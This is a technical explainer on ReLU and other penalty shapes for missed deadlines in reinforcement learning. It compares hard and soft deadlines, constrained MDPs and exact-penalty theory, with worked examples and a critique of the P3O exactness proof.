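# ReLU penalties for missed deadlines in reinforcement learning, and whether they enforce hard limits

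## What does it mean for a learning agent to respect a deadline?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical score of the results. Many of these tasks have time limits. A factory may have promised an order by a certain date, or a control computer may have a few milliseconds to respond to a sensor. Engineers usually convey such a limit by subtracting from the score when the work is late. One common version, the ReLU penalty, subtracts nothing if the work is on time and an amount proportional to the delay if it is late. Whether this makes a program keep its deadlines depends partly on what "keeping" them means, and researchers in scheduling and machine learning have meant several different things by it.

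### A scheduling agent

*Deep Q-Networks for Minimizing Total Tardiness on a Single Machine* (2024) describes a program, the *agent*, that learns in what order to run a queue of jobs in a workshop with one machine. Each job has a due date and needs a known amount of machine time. The machine handles one job at a time, without interrupting a job once it has started. At each decision the agent reads the *state* of the workshop, here a table with two entries per job: whether the job already has a place in the schedule, and how urgent it is (the time left until its due date, divided by the machine time it needs). The agent then takes an *action*. In this design it chooses one of four standard rules, such as "earliest due date first" or "shortest job first", and the rule determines which job runs next. Training adjusts the agent's *policy*, which assigns to each state an action or a set of probabilities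 over actions.

After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a number computed by a formula that the designer wrote. Training aims to raise the *return*, the sum of the rewards over a whole run. An action that earns a good reward can still lower the return. In a queue, for example, a long job may finish on time but push several others past their due dates. The workshop researchers had this problem with one component of their rewards, which scored only the job just chosen. It gave favourable marks in the early slots, where most jobs finish on time anyway. No reward that included this component gave the best schedule at any queue size they tried.

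Most reinforcement learning also uses a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they are. Under the convention in lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2020), a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^(k−1). The workshop agent had γ = 0.9, so a penalty at the tenth decision counts about 39 per cent (0.9^9) as much as the same penalty at the first. Discounting therefore makes lateness at the back of the queue count less than lateness at the front, which the designer may not have intended.

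If a job finishes at time T and its deadline is D, its *lateness* is T − D, which is negative if the job is early. Its *tardiness* is max(0, T − D), which equals the lateness if the job is late and zero otherwise. Tardiness is the function max(0, x) applied to lateness. This function is called the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, and is best known as a component of neural networks.

The same paper calculates total tardiness for a five-job example. If the machine runs the jobs in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, job 4 finishes at time 11 against a due date of 7, and job 5 at time 16 against a due date of 11. The other jobs are on time, so total tardiness is 4 + 5 = 9. In the order 3, 2, 5, 1, 4, three jobs are late, by 1, 8 and 9 units, and the total is 18. Job 1 needs two units of machine time and is due at time 6. In the first order it has a lateness of −4 but a tardiness of 0, so its earliness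 does not offset the delays of jobs 4 and 5.

Finding the order with the least total tardiness is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the queue grows, which is why researchers try learning. With its best reward, the agent reduced total tardiness by 14.33 per cent on average compared with the earliest-due-date rule, but nothing in its objective forbade lateness.

### Hard and soft deadlines

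Scheduling theory has separate words for these two demands. *Scheduling Problems and Solutions* (Schwiegelshohn, 2006) uses *due date* for a time after which finishing a job brings a penalty, and *deadline* for a time the job must meet. The workshop agent has only due dates in this sense.

Real-time computing, the study of systems whose results must be both correct and on time, draws a similar distinction, between hard and soft deadlines. In *Soft Real-Time Scheduling*, Erickson and Anderson define a hard real-time system as one that is correct only if every job completes by its deadline. Their example is the task that moves an aircraft's rudder in response to the pilot's controls, where one miss could cause a crash. Guo and Baruah (2015), in *A Neurodynamic Approach for Real-Time Scheduling via Maximizing Piecewise Linear Utility*, count a missed hard deadline as a catastrophic failure,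 while a missed soft deadline only lowers the quality of the service. For example, a video decoder that runs at 50 frames per second has 20 milliseconds for each frame. If it takes longer, the picture may visibly skip, but playback continues.

The hard standard allows no missed deadlines, so a rudder controller that misses one in a million is incorrect, however well it performs on average. Designers therefore plan for the longest time each task could take, and they usually end up with more computing capacity than the system needs in normal operation.

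Soft standards vary much more. Some require a task to meet at least h of any k consecutive deadlines. Others require only bounded tardiness, so a task may miss every deadline as long as its tardiness stays under a fixed bound. Erickson and Anderson describe a schedule that achieves bounded tardiness but fails the hard standard. Three tasks share two processors, and each needs 2 milliseconds of processing in every 3. If the system always runs the two jobs with the nearest deadlines, the third task misses every deadline, but never by more than 1 millisecond. Another schedule would meet all the deadlines, though one task would have to keep moving between processors.

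Attaching a large value to a soft deadline does not make it hard, because the scheduler can still give it up to meet other deadlines. In Guo and Baruah's model, each job has a value for finishing on time, and the scheduler looks for the schedule with the highest total. When there is more work than the machine can do, the scheduler has to drop some jobs, so Guo and Baruah require the value of any one critical job to exceed the combined value of all the non-critical jobs. This prevents non-critical jobs from displacing a critical one, but if two critical jobs do not both fit, the scheduler still gives up one of them.

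### A separate cost, or a penalty inside the reward

Reinforcement learning has its own way of keeping a limit apart from the score. Its basic model, the *Markov decision process*, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward function. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) adds a second function, the cost, and a threshold ξ that the expected total cost may not exceed. In the form that Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list among the most popular, the problem is:

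maximise E[discounted sum of rewards], subject to E[discounted sum of costs] ≤ ξ.

Here E is the expected value, the average over all possible runs weighted by their probability. A policy that satisfies the condition is *feasible*, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return. On its page about the Safety Gym benchmark, OpenAI acknowledged that researchers had not agreed on the right formalism for safe exploration, but judged this one the most sensible. Later work, including *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) and *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still places the limit on the expected cumulative cost.

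Suppose that the workshop earns money for each finished job and that the cost is minutes of tardiness. In a CMDP, the designer sets how many minutes are acceptable without having to say what each minute is worth. With a penalty inside the reward, the designer instead chooses a *scaling factor* κ, the amount subtracted from the earnings for each minute of tardiness. The learning algorithm receives only the net figure, so it cannot distinguish a run that earns 10 and loses 3 to lateness from a punctual run that earns 7. This objective sets no limit on lateness.

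Subtracting a penalty from the reward and constraining the expected cost are closely related mathematically. When reward and cost share a discount factor, the expected return of "reward minus κ times cost" equals the expected reward minus κ times the expected cost. Wachi and colleagues cite this additivity as a reason the expected-cost form is popular, since it lets researchers treat a constrained problem much like an ordinary one.

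*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) puts the penalty in the reward and adds the agent's accumulated cost to the state. If a limit must hold in every run, the right action depends on how much of the allowance is gone, and a policy that ignores this may be worse than the best one or may break the limit. For a deadline, the allowance is time, so an agent that cannot observe the time left cannot be expected to meet the deadline, whatever the penalty. The workshop agent observes the time left indirectly, through the urgency of each job.

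In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), feasibility is a property of a policy, usually the final one, and doesn't guarantee that the agent met its deadlines during training. Wachi and colleagues note that for planetary exploration or medical treatment, some researchers want the limit to hold at every step of training too. A ReLU penalty is poorly suited to this requirement because it is zero in every run that meets the deadline, so the agent has to miss a deadline before it can learn from the penalty.

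### Four meanings of "the deadline is respected"

In the workshop, all the job lengths are known and fixed, so a given order of jobs always produces the same completion times, and a job meets its deadline if T ≤ D. In most other settings, job lengths vary, machines jam, or the policy chooses actions at random, so the same policy can produce a range of completion times. Jiang and colleagues distinguish four requirements that a designer might set in such cases, and all four can also be applied to deadlines.

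The table applies them to two invented batches of ten jobs, where each job in a batch is an equally likely outcome. In one batch, five jobs finish 4 minutes early and five finish 4 minutes late. In the other, nine finish 4 minutes early and one finishes 40 minutes late. P is probability, and α and β are tolerances the designer picks.

| Meaning | Condition | Five jobs 4 min late | One job 40 min late |
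|---|---|---|---|
| On average | E[T] ≤ D | Holds: average lateness is 0 | Fails: average lateness is 0.4 min |
| With high probability | P(T > D) ≤ α | Half the jobs miss | A tenth of the jobs miss |
| With small expected excess | E[max(0, T − D)] ≤ β | Average tardiness is 2 min | Average tardiness is 4 min |
| In every run | T ≤ D without exception | Fails | Fails |

A CMDP imposes the condition on the average if the designer uses elapsed time as the cost and D as the threshold. This condition accepts the batch in which half the jobs miss the deadline, because each minute early cancels a minute late, but rejects the batch in which nine out of ten jobs are on time. It is therefore a poor measure of whether individual customers get their orders on time.

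A *chance constraint* limits the probability of being late, regardless of how late. With many deadlines, the usual concern is the probability of missing at least one, which is hard to handle directly. Wachi and colleagues describe a workaround from control theory based on the fact that the probability of at least one violation is never greater than the expected number of violations. If each of ten jobs has a 1 per cent chance of being late, the expected number of late jobs is 0.1, so the chance that any job is late is at most 10 per cent.

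The *expected-excess constraint* limits average tardiness. Since tardiness is never negative, early jobs cannot offset late ones. Jiang and colleagues classify this condition as "Conditional Value at Risk", although that name usually refers to the average loss within some worst fraction of cases. Because the constraint depends on the length of each delay, it ranks the two batches in the opposite order from the chance constraint. With β at 3 minutes, the batch with five late jobs meets the expected-excess constraint and the batch with one does not. With α at 20 per cent, only the batch with one late job meets the chance constraint. Which constraint is right depends on whether the harm comes from being late at all or from the length of the wait.

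The last condition, a *worst-case constraint*, is what a hard deadline means. Any policy that satisfies it also satisfies the other three, even when both tolerances are zero. The closest condition that Wachi and colleagues give must hold with probability 1, which is equivalent when the number of possible runs is finite.

Although a CMDP's threshold applies to an expected value, it can express more than the weak condition on the average, depending on the choice of cost and threshold. If the cost is 1 for a late job and 0 for a punctual one, the expected cost of a single job is its probability of being late. If the cost is tardiness, the threshold caps the expected tardiness. If that threshold is zero, then (discounting aside) the probability of a late run must be zero, because tardiness is never negative and any positive probability of lateness would raise its average above zero.

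If R is everything else the agent earns in a run, then, ignoring discounting, training with a ReLU penalty aims to maximise E[R] − κ·E[max(0, T − D)]. This objective includes average tardiness, but it has no thresholds α or β and no requirement that T stay below D. Which of the four conditions the trained policy satisfies depends on κ, the spread of completion times and the other rewards available.

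## How is a deadline written into a reward?

Subtracting κ times the tardiness is one way to put a deadline into a reward. Some designers instead subtract a fixed amount for every miss, others square the tardiness, and a technique from mathematical optimisation penalises an agent for coming close to the deadline. All of these discourage lateness, but they can lead the same agent to finish at very different times because the penalty changes differently with each hour.

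### Four shapes

The table gives the penalty subtracted from the reward of a job that finishes at time T. The designer chooses the positive numbers F, κ, c and μ. The *slope* is the rate at which the penalty grows as the job finishes later, and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Penalty | Amount subtracted | Slope just before D | At the deadline | Slope after D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat charge | F if T > D, otherwise 0 | 0 | Jumps from 0 to F as soon as D has passed | 0 |
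| ReLU | κ·max(0, T − D) | 0 | No jump, but the slope changes from 0 to κ | κ |
| Quadratic | c·max(0, T − D)² | 0 | No jump, and the slope is still 0 | 2c(T − D) |
| Logarithmic barrier | −μ·ln(D − T), for T < D only | μ/(D − T), which grows without limit | Infinite | Undefined |

A flat penalty subtracts the same amount from the reward whether a job is a minute late or a day late. Flat penalties are common in scheduling, where researchers often judge a method by the number of deadlines it misses. *An Agentic AI Framework with Large Language Models and Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which schedules drone deliveries, subtracts a constant for each missed deadline. *TempoNet* (2026), a scheduler for real-time computing tasks, does the same and adds a reward for each completed job. Its documentation describes the penalty as a soft constraint that approximates the hard requirement.

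A ReLU penalty is tiny for a job that is barely late, but it grows at the full rate κ as soon as the deadline passes. A quadratic penalty also starts at zero, but its growth rate starts at zero too and rises with the delay. If the penalty for one hour late is c, the penalty for ten hours is 100c, so it penalizes short delays lightly and long ones very heavily.

The logarithmic barrier is the only one of the four that affects an agent before the deadline. It comes from interior-point methods, which solve constrained optimisation problems by moving only through solutions that satisfy every limit. Some of a learning agent's early runs will be late, and the barrier is undefined for those runs, so the designer needs another rule for them.

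### The shapes applied to one job

The following example is invented, and its figures were calculated for this comparison. An agent decides how many hours t to work on a job before handing it in. The result is worth 20·ln(1 + t), so its value grows at a rate of 20/(1 + t) per hour, and each hour adds less than the one before. The deadline is D = 10 hours, and the agent can work for at most 30 hours. Nothing is random, so the finishing time T equals t.

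Ten hours of work are worth 48.0 and thirty hours are worth 68.7. With no penalty, the agent works all 30.

With a ReLU penalty, the agent should continue past the deadline for as long as the work earns more than κ per hour. At κ = 1 this is true until t = 19, so the job is nine hours late. At κ = 2 the agent stops at the deadline, t = 10, because the work then earns only 20/11 ≈ 1.82 per hour. The smallest κ that makes the agent stop on time is therefore 20/11, which optimisation theory calls the Lagrange multiplier of the limit. Any larger κ gives the same ten hours, so the designer doesn't have to find the exact value. A κ below 20/31 ≈ 0.65 has no effect on the agent's choice, since even the thirtieth hour earns more than that.

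A quadratic penalty always leaves the job slightly late. The best choice is t = 10.84 at c = 1, 10.09 at c = 10 and 10.009 at c = 100. No finite c makes it exactly 10, because at the deadline the penalty's slope is zero while the reward from working is still rising by 1.82 per hour. With the barrier, the agent leaves some of its allowed time unused, stopping at 9.48 hours when μ = 1 and at 9.95 when μ = 0.1.

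By contrast, a flat penalty of any size leads the agent to work either ten hours or all 30, because once the agent is late, working longer doesn't increase the penalty. Before the penalty, working 30 hours earns 20·ln(31/11) ≈ 20.7 more reward than stopping at ten. The agent therefore works 30 hours if the penalty is 20 and ten hours if it is 21.

The effect of a ReLU penalty depends on its slope, while the effect of a flat charge depends on its total size. If the agent could work for up to 100 hours, the flat charge would have to exceed 44.3 to have any effect, but the critical κ would still be 1.82. To set a flat charge, a designer therefore has to know the most that an agent could ever gain by being late. To set the ReLU penalty, the designer only needs to know the rate of gain at the deadline, at least in this example.

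This slope is enough because the returns diminish smoothly. If the customer paid an extra 15 for a feature that took until hour 12 to build, the slope κ would have to exceed about 9.2 to keep the agent to ten hours, because the penalty for two hours of tardiness would have to cancel the lump sum.

### Why designers combine them

These calculations assume that the agent finds the best choice. Many learning algorithms instead adjust a policy in small steps in the direction that increases the reward, and the shape of the penalty affects them differently.

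If the penalty in the same example is a flat charge of 25, stopping at ten hours is best, with a net reward of 48.0 against 43.7 for working 30 hours. But an agent that works 30 hours does worse if it tries 29, because it earns less and still incurs the full charge. The net reward keeps falling as the agent shortens the job, to about 23.0 just past the deadline, and then jumps to 48.0 at the deadline, so an algorithm that follows small improvements stays at 30 hours. With a ReLU penalty at κ = 2, every hour the agent cuts from a late job raises the net reward, so small steps lead back to the deadline.

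The ReLU penalty has a weakness close to the deadline. At κ = 2, an agent that finishes one minute late gains 0.030 in reward but loses 0.033 to the penalty. The net loss is 0.003 on a reward of 48, which random variation during training could easily hide. A flat penalty makes the same one-minute miss clearly worse than finishing on time.

Combining the two can also reduce the flat charge needed. With κ = 1 alone, the agent works 19 hours because its reward is 2.96 higher than if it stopped at ten. Adding a flat charge of 3 is therefore enough to make ten hours the best choice, whereas a flat charge alone would need to exceed 20.7. However, an algorithm that takes small steps might still stop at 19 hours, because rewards are lower on the way from 19 to ten. Such an algorithm still needs κ above 1.82, and the flat charge then mainly discourages small misses.

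A reward can combine a penalty that grows with waiting time and fixed penalties for missing deadlines. *Rule-based and reinforcement-learning policies for resource allocation in a pediatric echo lab* (2025) simulates a clinic that gives children heart ultrasounds. Every minute, the reward function subtracts 4 points for each waiting patient who arrived on time and 2 for each who arrived late. It also subtracts 10 points if anyone is still waiting after 5 pm, and another 50 if anyone is still in the hospital after 7 pm. The per-minute penalties reflect the steadily growing discomfort of waiting, while the evening penalties are the same however many patients remain.

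*Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems* (Blanco, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate combination. Its agent schedules neural-network computations, some with hard deadlines and some with soft ones, on six specialised processors. For work with a soft deadline, the reward includes 0.01 if it finishes on time and −0.11 if it does not. The reward also includes a term proportional to the time left before the deadline at completion, divided by the total time allowed. Unlike a ReLU, this term is linear on both sides of the deadline, so the agent gains by finishing early at the same rate as it loses by finishing late. Of these two terms, only the first distinguishes a missed deadline from any other delay.

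For hard deadlines, Blanco and colleagues subtract a flat 30 points from the reward for each miss. They chose the number by testing combinations of settings in simulation, so that a hard miss would make the total reward negative whatever the other terms contributed. The penalty outweighs the gain from turning 250 soft misses into successes, if the other terms stay the same. The agent gets no reward for finishing hard-deadline tasks early, so it is free to use the spare time for soft-deadline tasks. The researchers still do not rely on the reward to protect the hard deadlines, and a separate program checks each proposed schedule before it runs.

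### Charging for unfinished work

Some jobs end at the deadline whether or not they are complete. For example, the owner of an electric car might drive away at five o'clock with whatever charge the battery has. Tardiness is undefined for these jobs, so the designer has to measure the violation another way, usually by the amount of work left undone.

Yu, Xu and Tong (2016), in *Deadline Scheduling as Restless Bandits*, used this kind of penalty for a charging station with more cars than chargers. A *restless bandit* is a decision problem in which an agent can attend to only a few of many items at a time, while the others keep changing. Here the items are cars, whose deadlines approach whether or not they are charging. In each time slot, the station earns one unit of money for every car it charges and pays the current cost of electricity. In a car's last slot before departure, the station also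 pays a penalty that depends on B, the units of charge still missing. The researchers set this penalty at 0.2B² in most of their simulations, so one missing unit costs 0.2, two cost 0.8 and three cost 1.8.

The problem is too large to solve exactly, so Yu and colleagues rank the cars by a priority score called the Whittle index and charge those with the highest scores. When the cost of electricity is constant, the score has an exact formula. For a car with time to spare, it is the profit on one unit of charge. For a car with no time to spare, it also includes how much one unit of charge now would reduce the final penalty, discounted for the time until departure. The score therefore depends on the slope of the penalty, not its total.

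Because the quadratic penalty gets steeper with each missing unit, the station gives cars that will miss their targets in any case priority over cars that can still be full. With a profit per unit of 0.5, as in one of their simulations, and no discounting, a car that must charge in every remaining slot to be full scores 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. A car that will be one unit short even if it charges in every slot scores 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, and one that will be two units short scores 1.5. Favouring the cars that will fall short is reasonable if a nearly full battery is almost as useful as a full one, but it is a poor policy for jobs that are worthless until they are complete. A linear penalty would score all three cars equally. A fixed penalty for any shortfall would favour only the car that can still be full, but the formula does not cover this case because it applies only to convex penalties, whose slope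 never decreases.

Yu and colleagues regard their deadlines as soft and propose hardening them by making the penalty much larger than the processing cost. To simulate hard deadlines, they used a penalty of 10B for B units of unfinished work, with a profit of only 0.05 per unit. They state that the best policy under these numbers is to finish as many jobs as possible. Strictly, the penalty favors finishing as much work as possible, which can require a different policy. One car that leaves three units short incurs a penalty of 30, the same total as three cars that each leave one unit short.

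In their results, a modified ranking that favoured jobs with less time to spare and more work remaining raised the total reward but completed fewer jobs, because it left many of them with a small amount undone. A ranking that favoured jobs with less work remaining completed considerably more jobs. Raising the factor from 10 to 100 would not remove this conflict, since each missing unit would still reduce the reward by the same amount, whichever job it belonged to. A penalty for each incomplete job, regardless of how much was undone, would address it directly.

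Later researchers have used the same model, sometimes with a different penalty. Avrachenkov, Borkar and Shah (2024), in *Lagrange Index Policy for Restless Bandits with Average Reward*, kept the 0.2B² charge and trained a neural network to estimate the values needed to compute a different priority score, which performed about as well as the Whittle index on this problem. Sharma and Meshram (2026), in *Outcome-Fair Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Stochastic Deadline Scheduling*, used a linear charge of 1.5B in one simulation.

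In another simulation, Sharma and Meshram combined a bonus for completing a job, a penalty for each missing unit and a penalty for each unit of service spent on a job that failed. The last is meant to discourage the station from serving cars that probably won't be full in time. For one group of customers, the bonus was 7, the penalty per missing unit 1.5 and the penalty per wasted unit 0.2. If a car needed six units and received five, the station would lose 7 + 1.5 + 1.0 = 9.5, counting the lost bonus. If the car received only four, the loss would be 10.8. Losing the bonus has the same effect as a flat penalty, and it accounts for most of the loss in both cases.

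### When the penalty comes only at the end

In all these charging models, the penalty for unfinished charging falls in a car's last time slot, after most of the decisions that caused it. That single number does not show which decisions were at fault, so the algorithm has to work this out by comparing many runs, each affected by dozens of other decisions. Discounting makes this harder by reducing the penalty's weight in earlier decisions.

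The designer can spread a ReLU penalty on tardiness over the delay by subtracting κ for every hour that the job remains unfinished after the deadline, instead of subtracting κ·(T − D) when the job finishes. The total penalty is the same without discounting. The hourly penalty gives the agent feedback during the delay, but still none before the deadline.

*Exploiting the Flexibility of LLM Inference for Frequency Regulation Service* (Sun and Ding, 2026) measures the effect of late feedback in a simulated cluster of 10,000 graphics processors, which answers requests to language models and adjusts its power consumption to help stabilise the electricity grid. The scheduler makes a decision every 50 milliseconds, but the grid's target applies to average power over two seconds, so one reward covers 40 decisions. When the scheduler learned from that reward alone, its mean score for following the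 target was 0.799, and its lowest was 0.739, below the 0.75 that the American grid operator PJM requires in its qualification tests.

The researchers then trained a second network to divide each reward among the 40 decisions, and the mean score rose to 0.926. The reward measured power consumption, not lateness, so the size of the gain may not carry over to deadlines, but the difficulty of assigning one delayed reward to many decisions is the same. If the divided rewards, after discounting, add up to the original reward, every policy keeps its expected return, so the best policy doesn't change. In practice, the network only approximates this sum.

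*Hierarchical RL-MPC for Demand Response Scheduling* (Bloor, Del Rio Chanona and Tsay, 2025) deals with late feedback by starting the penalty before the deadline. Its agent runs a simulated plant that extracts nitrogen from air, which uses a lot of electricity. The plant can save money by producing more when electricity is cheap and storing the surplus in a tank. Some limits, such as the maximum impurity of the nitrogen, apply throughout the day, while others apply only at the end of the 24 hours, when the tank must be back at its middle level.

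For a limit that applies throughout, written as g(x) ≤ 0 where x is the state of the plant, the researchers use a ReLU penalty. At each time step t it subtracts:

κ·g(xₜ) if g(xₜ) > 0, and 0 otherwise.

For a limit that applies only at the end, h(x) ≤ 0, they use a quadratic penalty that begins at an activation time tₐ:

κ·h(xₜ)² if h(xₜ) > 0 and t > tₐ, and 0 otherwise.

The nitrogen in the tank has to be at an exact level, so the reward needs two such penalties, one for too much nitrogen and one for too little. A simulated day has 96 time steps. Penalizing only the last step would give the agent feedback about the tank once a day, while starting early gives it feedback at every step after tₐ.

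Unlike Sun and Ding's method, this changes the problem the agent is solving. An agent that lets the tank run low at hour 20 receives a penalty even if the level would have been right by hour 24. If tₐ is too early, the agent loses much of its freedom to shift production between cheap and expensive hours, and if it is too late, the agent has no time to refill the tank. Bloor and colleagues chose tₐ as a compromise.

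They tested the penalties on two agents. One controlled the plant directly, while the other only set a production target for a conventional controller that had a model of the plant and its limits. Both agents missed the final tank level, but the direct agent missed by much more, which the researchers attribute to its cautious production in the early hours. The direct agent also broke a temperature limit at hour 20, despite the ReLU penalty on that limit.

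Training lasted for at most 10,000 time steps, or about 104 simulated days. Longer training might have reduced these misses, but it would not necessarily have removed the one at the tank. As in the ten-hour job, a quadratic penalty is almost zero close to its target, so if ending the day with a slightly emptier tank saves electricity, even a perfectly trained agent will leave the tank slightly below its target.

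## When does a ReLU penalty reproduce the hard limit exactly?

In the ten-hour job, every κ above 20/11 made the agent stop exactly at the deadline, while no quadratic penalty did, however large. In optimisation theory, a penalty is *exact* if some finite scaling factor gives the penalised problem the same solution as the constrained one. Whether a ReLU penalty is exact, and how large κ must then be, depends on how the reward changes beyond the deadline. The simplest case has no chance delays, so a given choice always leads to the same completion time.

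### Why the kink matters

Eremin and Zangwill proposed the exact penalty method in the 1960s, according to *A unifying theory of exactness of linear penalty functions II* (2018). *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (Dolgopolik, 2018) brings many later exactness results under one theorem. Its penalty is κ·φ, where φ is any function that is zero at permitted points and positive everywhere else. For a deadline, φ could be the tardiness or its square. The penalty is exact at the constrained optimum x* if, for some finite κ, no nearby point has a better penalised score. Any larger κ then works too, because raising κ lowers the score only of points that break the limit.

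The smallest sufficient κ comes from comparing what a violation earns with what it costs. If R is the reward and y is a point just beyond the limit, the gain per unit of penalty is

(R(y) − R(x*)) / φ(y).

Dolgopolik proves that the penalty is exact at x* if and only if this ratio stays bounded above as y approaches x*. The smallest sufficient κ is then the ratio's largest limiting value, or zero if that value is negative.

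Suppose the reward is still rising by 2 per hour at the deadline, so a short delay of δ hours gains about 2δ. Under a ReLU penalty, φ is δ, so the ratio of gain to φ is about 2 for every short delay, and any κ above 2 makes the penalty larger than the gain. Under a quadratic penalty, φ is δ², so the ratio is about 2/δ, which is 20 for a delay of 0.1 hours and 200 for a delay of 0.01 hours. For any κ, the gain therefore exceeds the penalty when the delay is short enough.

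Unless the agent would have stopped by the deadline anyway, every smooth penalty has this problem, because φ is at its minimum at x* and a smooth function has zero slope there. A ReLU avoids the problem because it has a kink at D.

*A unifying theory of exactness of linear penalty functions II* notes that kinks in a penalty put off practitioners who do not know efficient methods for nonsmooth problems. Huyer and Neumaier devised a class of smooth penalties that can be exact. *Smooth exact penalty functions II* (2018) proves that such a penalty is exact precisely when the ordinary kinked penalty is, but the factor it needs grows roughly as the square of the factor the kinked penalty needs.

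Another option is to keep the smooth penalty and add a second term. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) combines a squared ReLU with a Lagrange multiplier on the constraint, and adjusts the multiplier during training. The multiplier provides the slope that the squared term lacks at the limit, and the squared term brings the policy back within the limit faster after a violation.

Dolgopolik's ratio test is local, meaning it only covers late choices near x*. A flat charge of any positive size passes it, because the gain from a delay shrinks to zero as the delay does, while the charge stays the same. But a flat charge of 20 failed in the ten-hour job, where the agent skipped the small delays and worked all 30 hours. To rule out every late choice, κ must be at least as large as the ratio for every late y. This condition is a rearrangement of the statement that no late choice beats x*.

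For a ReLU penalty, the local and global tests give the same result if each extra hour adds less reward than the one before, but they can differ if the reward includes a later lump sum, such as the bonus at hour 12.

### The proof in P3O

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, applied the exact penalty method to training a policy, and believed they were the first to do so. In each round, their algorithm, P3O, searches for a policy near the current one that raises the estimated reward while keeping the estimated expected cost below its threshold. It replaces the cost constraint with a penalty, subtracting κ times the ReLU of the excess cost from the estimated reward. Zhang and colleagues chose the ReLU over a squared penalty or a logarithmic barrier because those match the constrained problem only in a limit. They prove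 that the penalised and constrained problems have the same set of solutions if κ is at least the Lagrange multiplier λ*, or the largest multiplier when there are several constraints.

P3O applies the ReLU to a policy's expected cost, so a run that meets the deadline can offset one that misses it before the penalty is calculated. This can't happen when each policy's completion time is fixed, and the proof is easiest to follow in that case. Let R(x) be the reward of policy x, T(x) its completion time, and x* the best policy that meets the deadline D. The proof below is rewritten for one deadline and a reward to maximise.

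1. The penalised reward of any policy, R(x) − κ·max(0, T(x) − D), is at most R(x) − λ*·max(0, T(x) − D), because κ is at least λ* and tardiness is never negative.
2. This is at most R(x) − λ*·(T(x) − D), because max(0, T − D) is never smaller than T − D. For an early policy, this step replaces a penalty of zero with a bonus for the time left over.
3. The expression in step 2 is called the *Lagrangian*. It is at most R(x*) − λ*·(T(x*) − D), because x* maximises it.
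4. This equals R(x*), because either x* finishes exactly at the deadline or λ* is zero.

Since x* is on time, R(x*) is also its penalised reward, so no policy has a higher one.

The other half of the proof must show that no late policy ties with x*. If κ > λ*, the inequality in step 1 is strict for every late policy, so each scores less than x*. The theorem in P3O also allows κ = λ*, but the argument fails in that case. For example, if every extra hour is worth exactly 2, then λ* = 2, and a penalty of 2 per hour makes every late finish as good as a punctual one. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) requires κ > λ* in its general version of the theorem.

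Step 3 has a more serious gap. Zhang and colleagues justify this step by the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that a constrained optimum normally satisfies. One condition is that the Lagrangian has zero slope at x*. A function has zero slope at its maximum, but it can also have zero slope at a minimum or a lower local maximum.

Milosevic and colleagues give conditions under which a ReLU penalty can reproduce the hard limit exactly. The reward must be concave, which for a single quantity such as hours of work means that each additional hour adds no more reward than the previous one. The constrained quantity must be convex, so that each additional hour adds at least as much to it as the previous one. Some choice must also satisfy the limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). The Lagrangian is then concave, so any point where its slope is zero is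 a global maximum.

Whether reinforcement learning satisfies these conditions depends on which variables the algorithm optimises. In a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, a policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state. Expected reward and expected cost are linear in these frequencies, and therefore both concave and convex. Milosevic and colleagues describe optimising over the frequencies as the classical way to solve such problems. When the policy is a neural network, the algorithm optimises the network's weights instead, and reward and cost are generally neither concave nor convex in the weights. Zhang and colleagues state their theorem for the weights of a network, but they also describe policy optimisation as non-convex in the same paper. For a neural policy, therefore, κ ≥ λ* does not by itself guarantee exactness.

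### A limit that κ = 1 fails to hold

A small example shows what can go wrong. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, adapt it from Degrave and Korshunova:

minimise cos x, subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2.

Increasing x improves the objective by lowering cos x, but it also raises sin x towards its limit ε. Here sin x is analogous to the completion time and ε to the deadline. The best permitted x is at the limit, x* = arcsin ε, where the multiplier is λ* = ε/√(1 − ε²). With ε = 0.5, x* is about 0.52, the objective is 0.87 and the multiplier is 0.58.

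Ramirez and colleagues use the example against the *fixed weighted sum*, which adds the constrained quantity itself to the objective with a constant weight w. The sum here, cos x + w·sin x, is concave, so its minimum is always at one end of the interval. If w is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. If w is above 1, it is at 0, which leaves the whole allowance unused. No weight gives x*, including the multiplier, w = 0.58, for which x* maximizes the sum on the interval. Step 3 of the P3O proof requires x* to minimize the Lagrangian, but here x* maximizes it.

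A ReLU penalty can still find x*. The paper does not work out the factor it needs, but the calculation is short. The penalised objective is

cos x + κ·max(0, sin x − ε).

Up to x* there is no penalty and the objective falls, so x* is the best of the permitted points. Beyond x* the objective is concave, so its minimum there is at one of the ends, x* or π/2. At x* it equals √(1 − ε²), and at π/2 it equals κ(1 − ε). The permitted point wins or ties if κ(1 − ε) ≥ √(1 − ε²), which simplifies to

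κ ≥ √((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)).

| Limit ε | Constrained optimum x* | Multiplier λ* | Smallest κ for the ReLU penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 1.73 |
| 0.9 | 1.12 | 2.06 | 4.36 |

With ε = 0.5, κ = 1 passes the usual test by a comfortable margin. But the penalised objective is 0.87 at x* and only 0.50 at π/2, so the optimum is π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. With ε = 0.1, κ has to be eleven times the multiplier.

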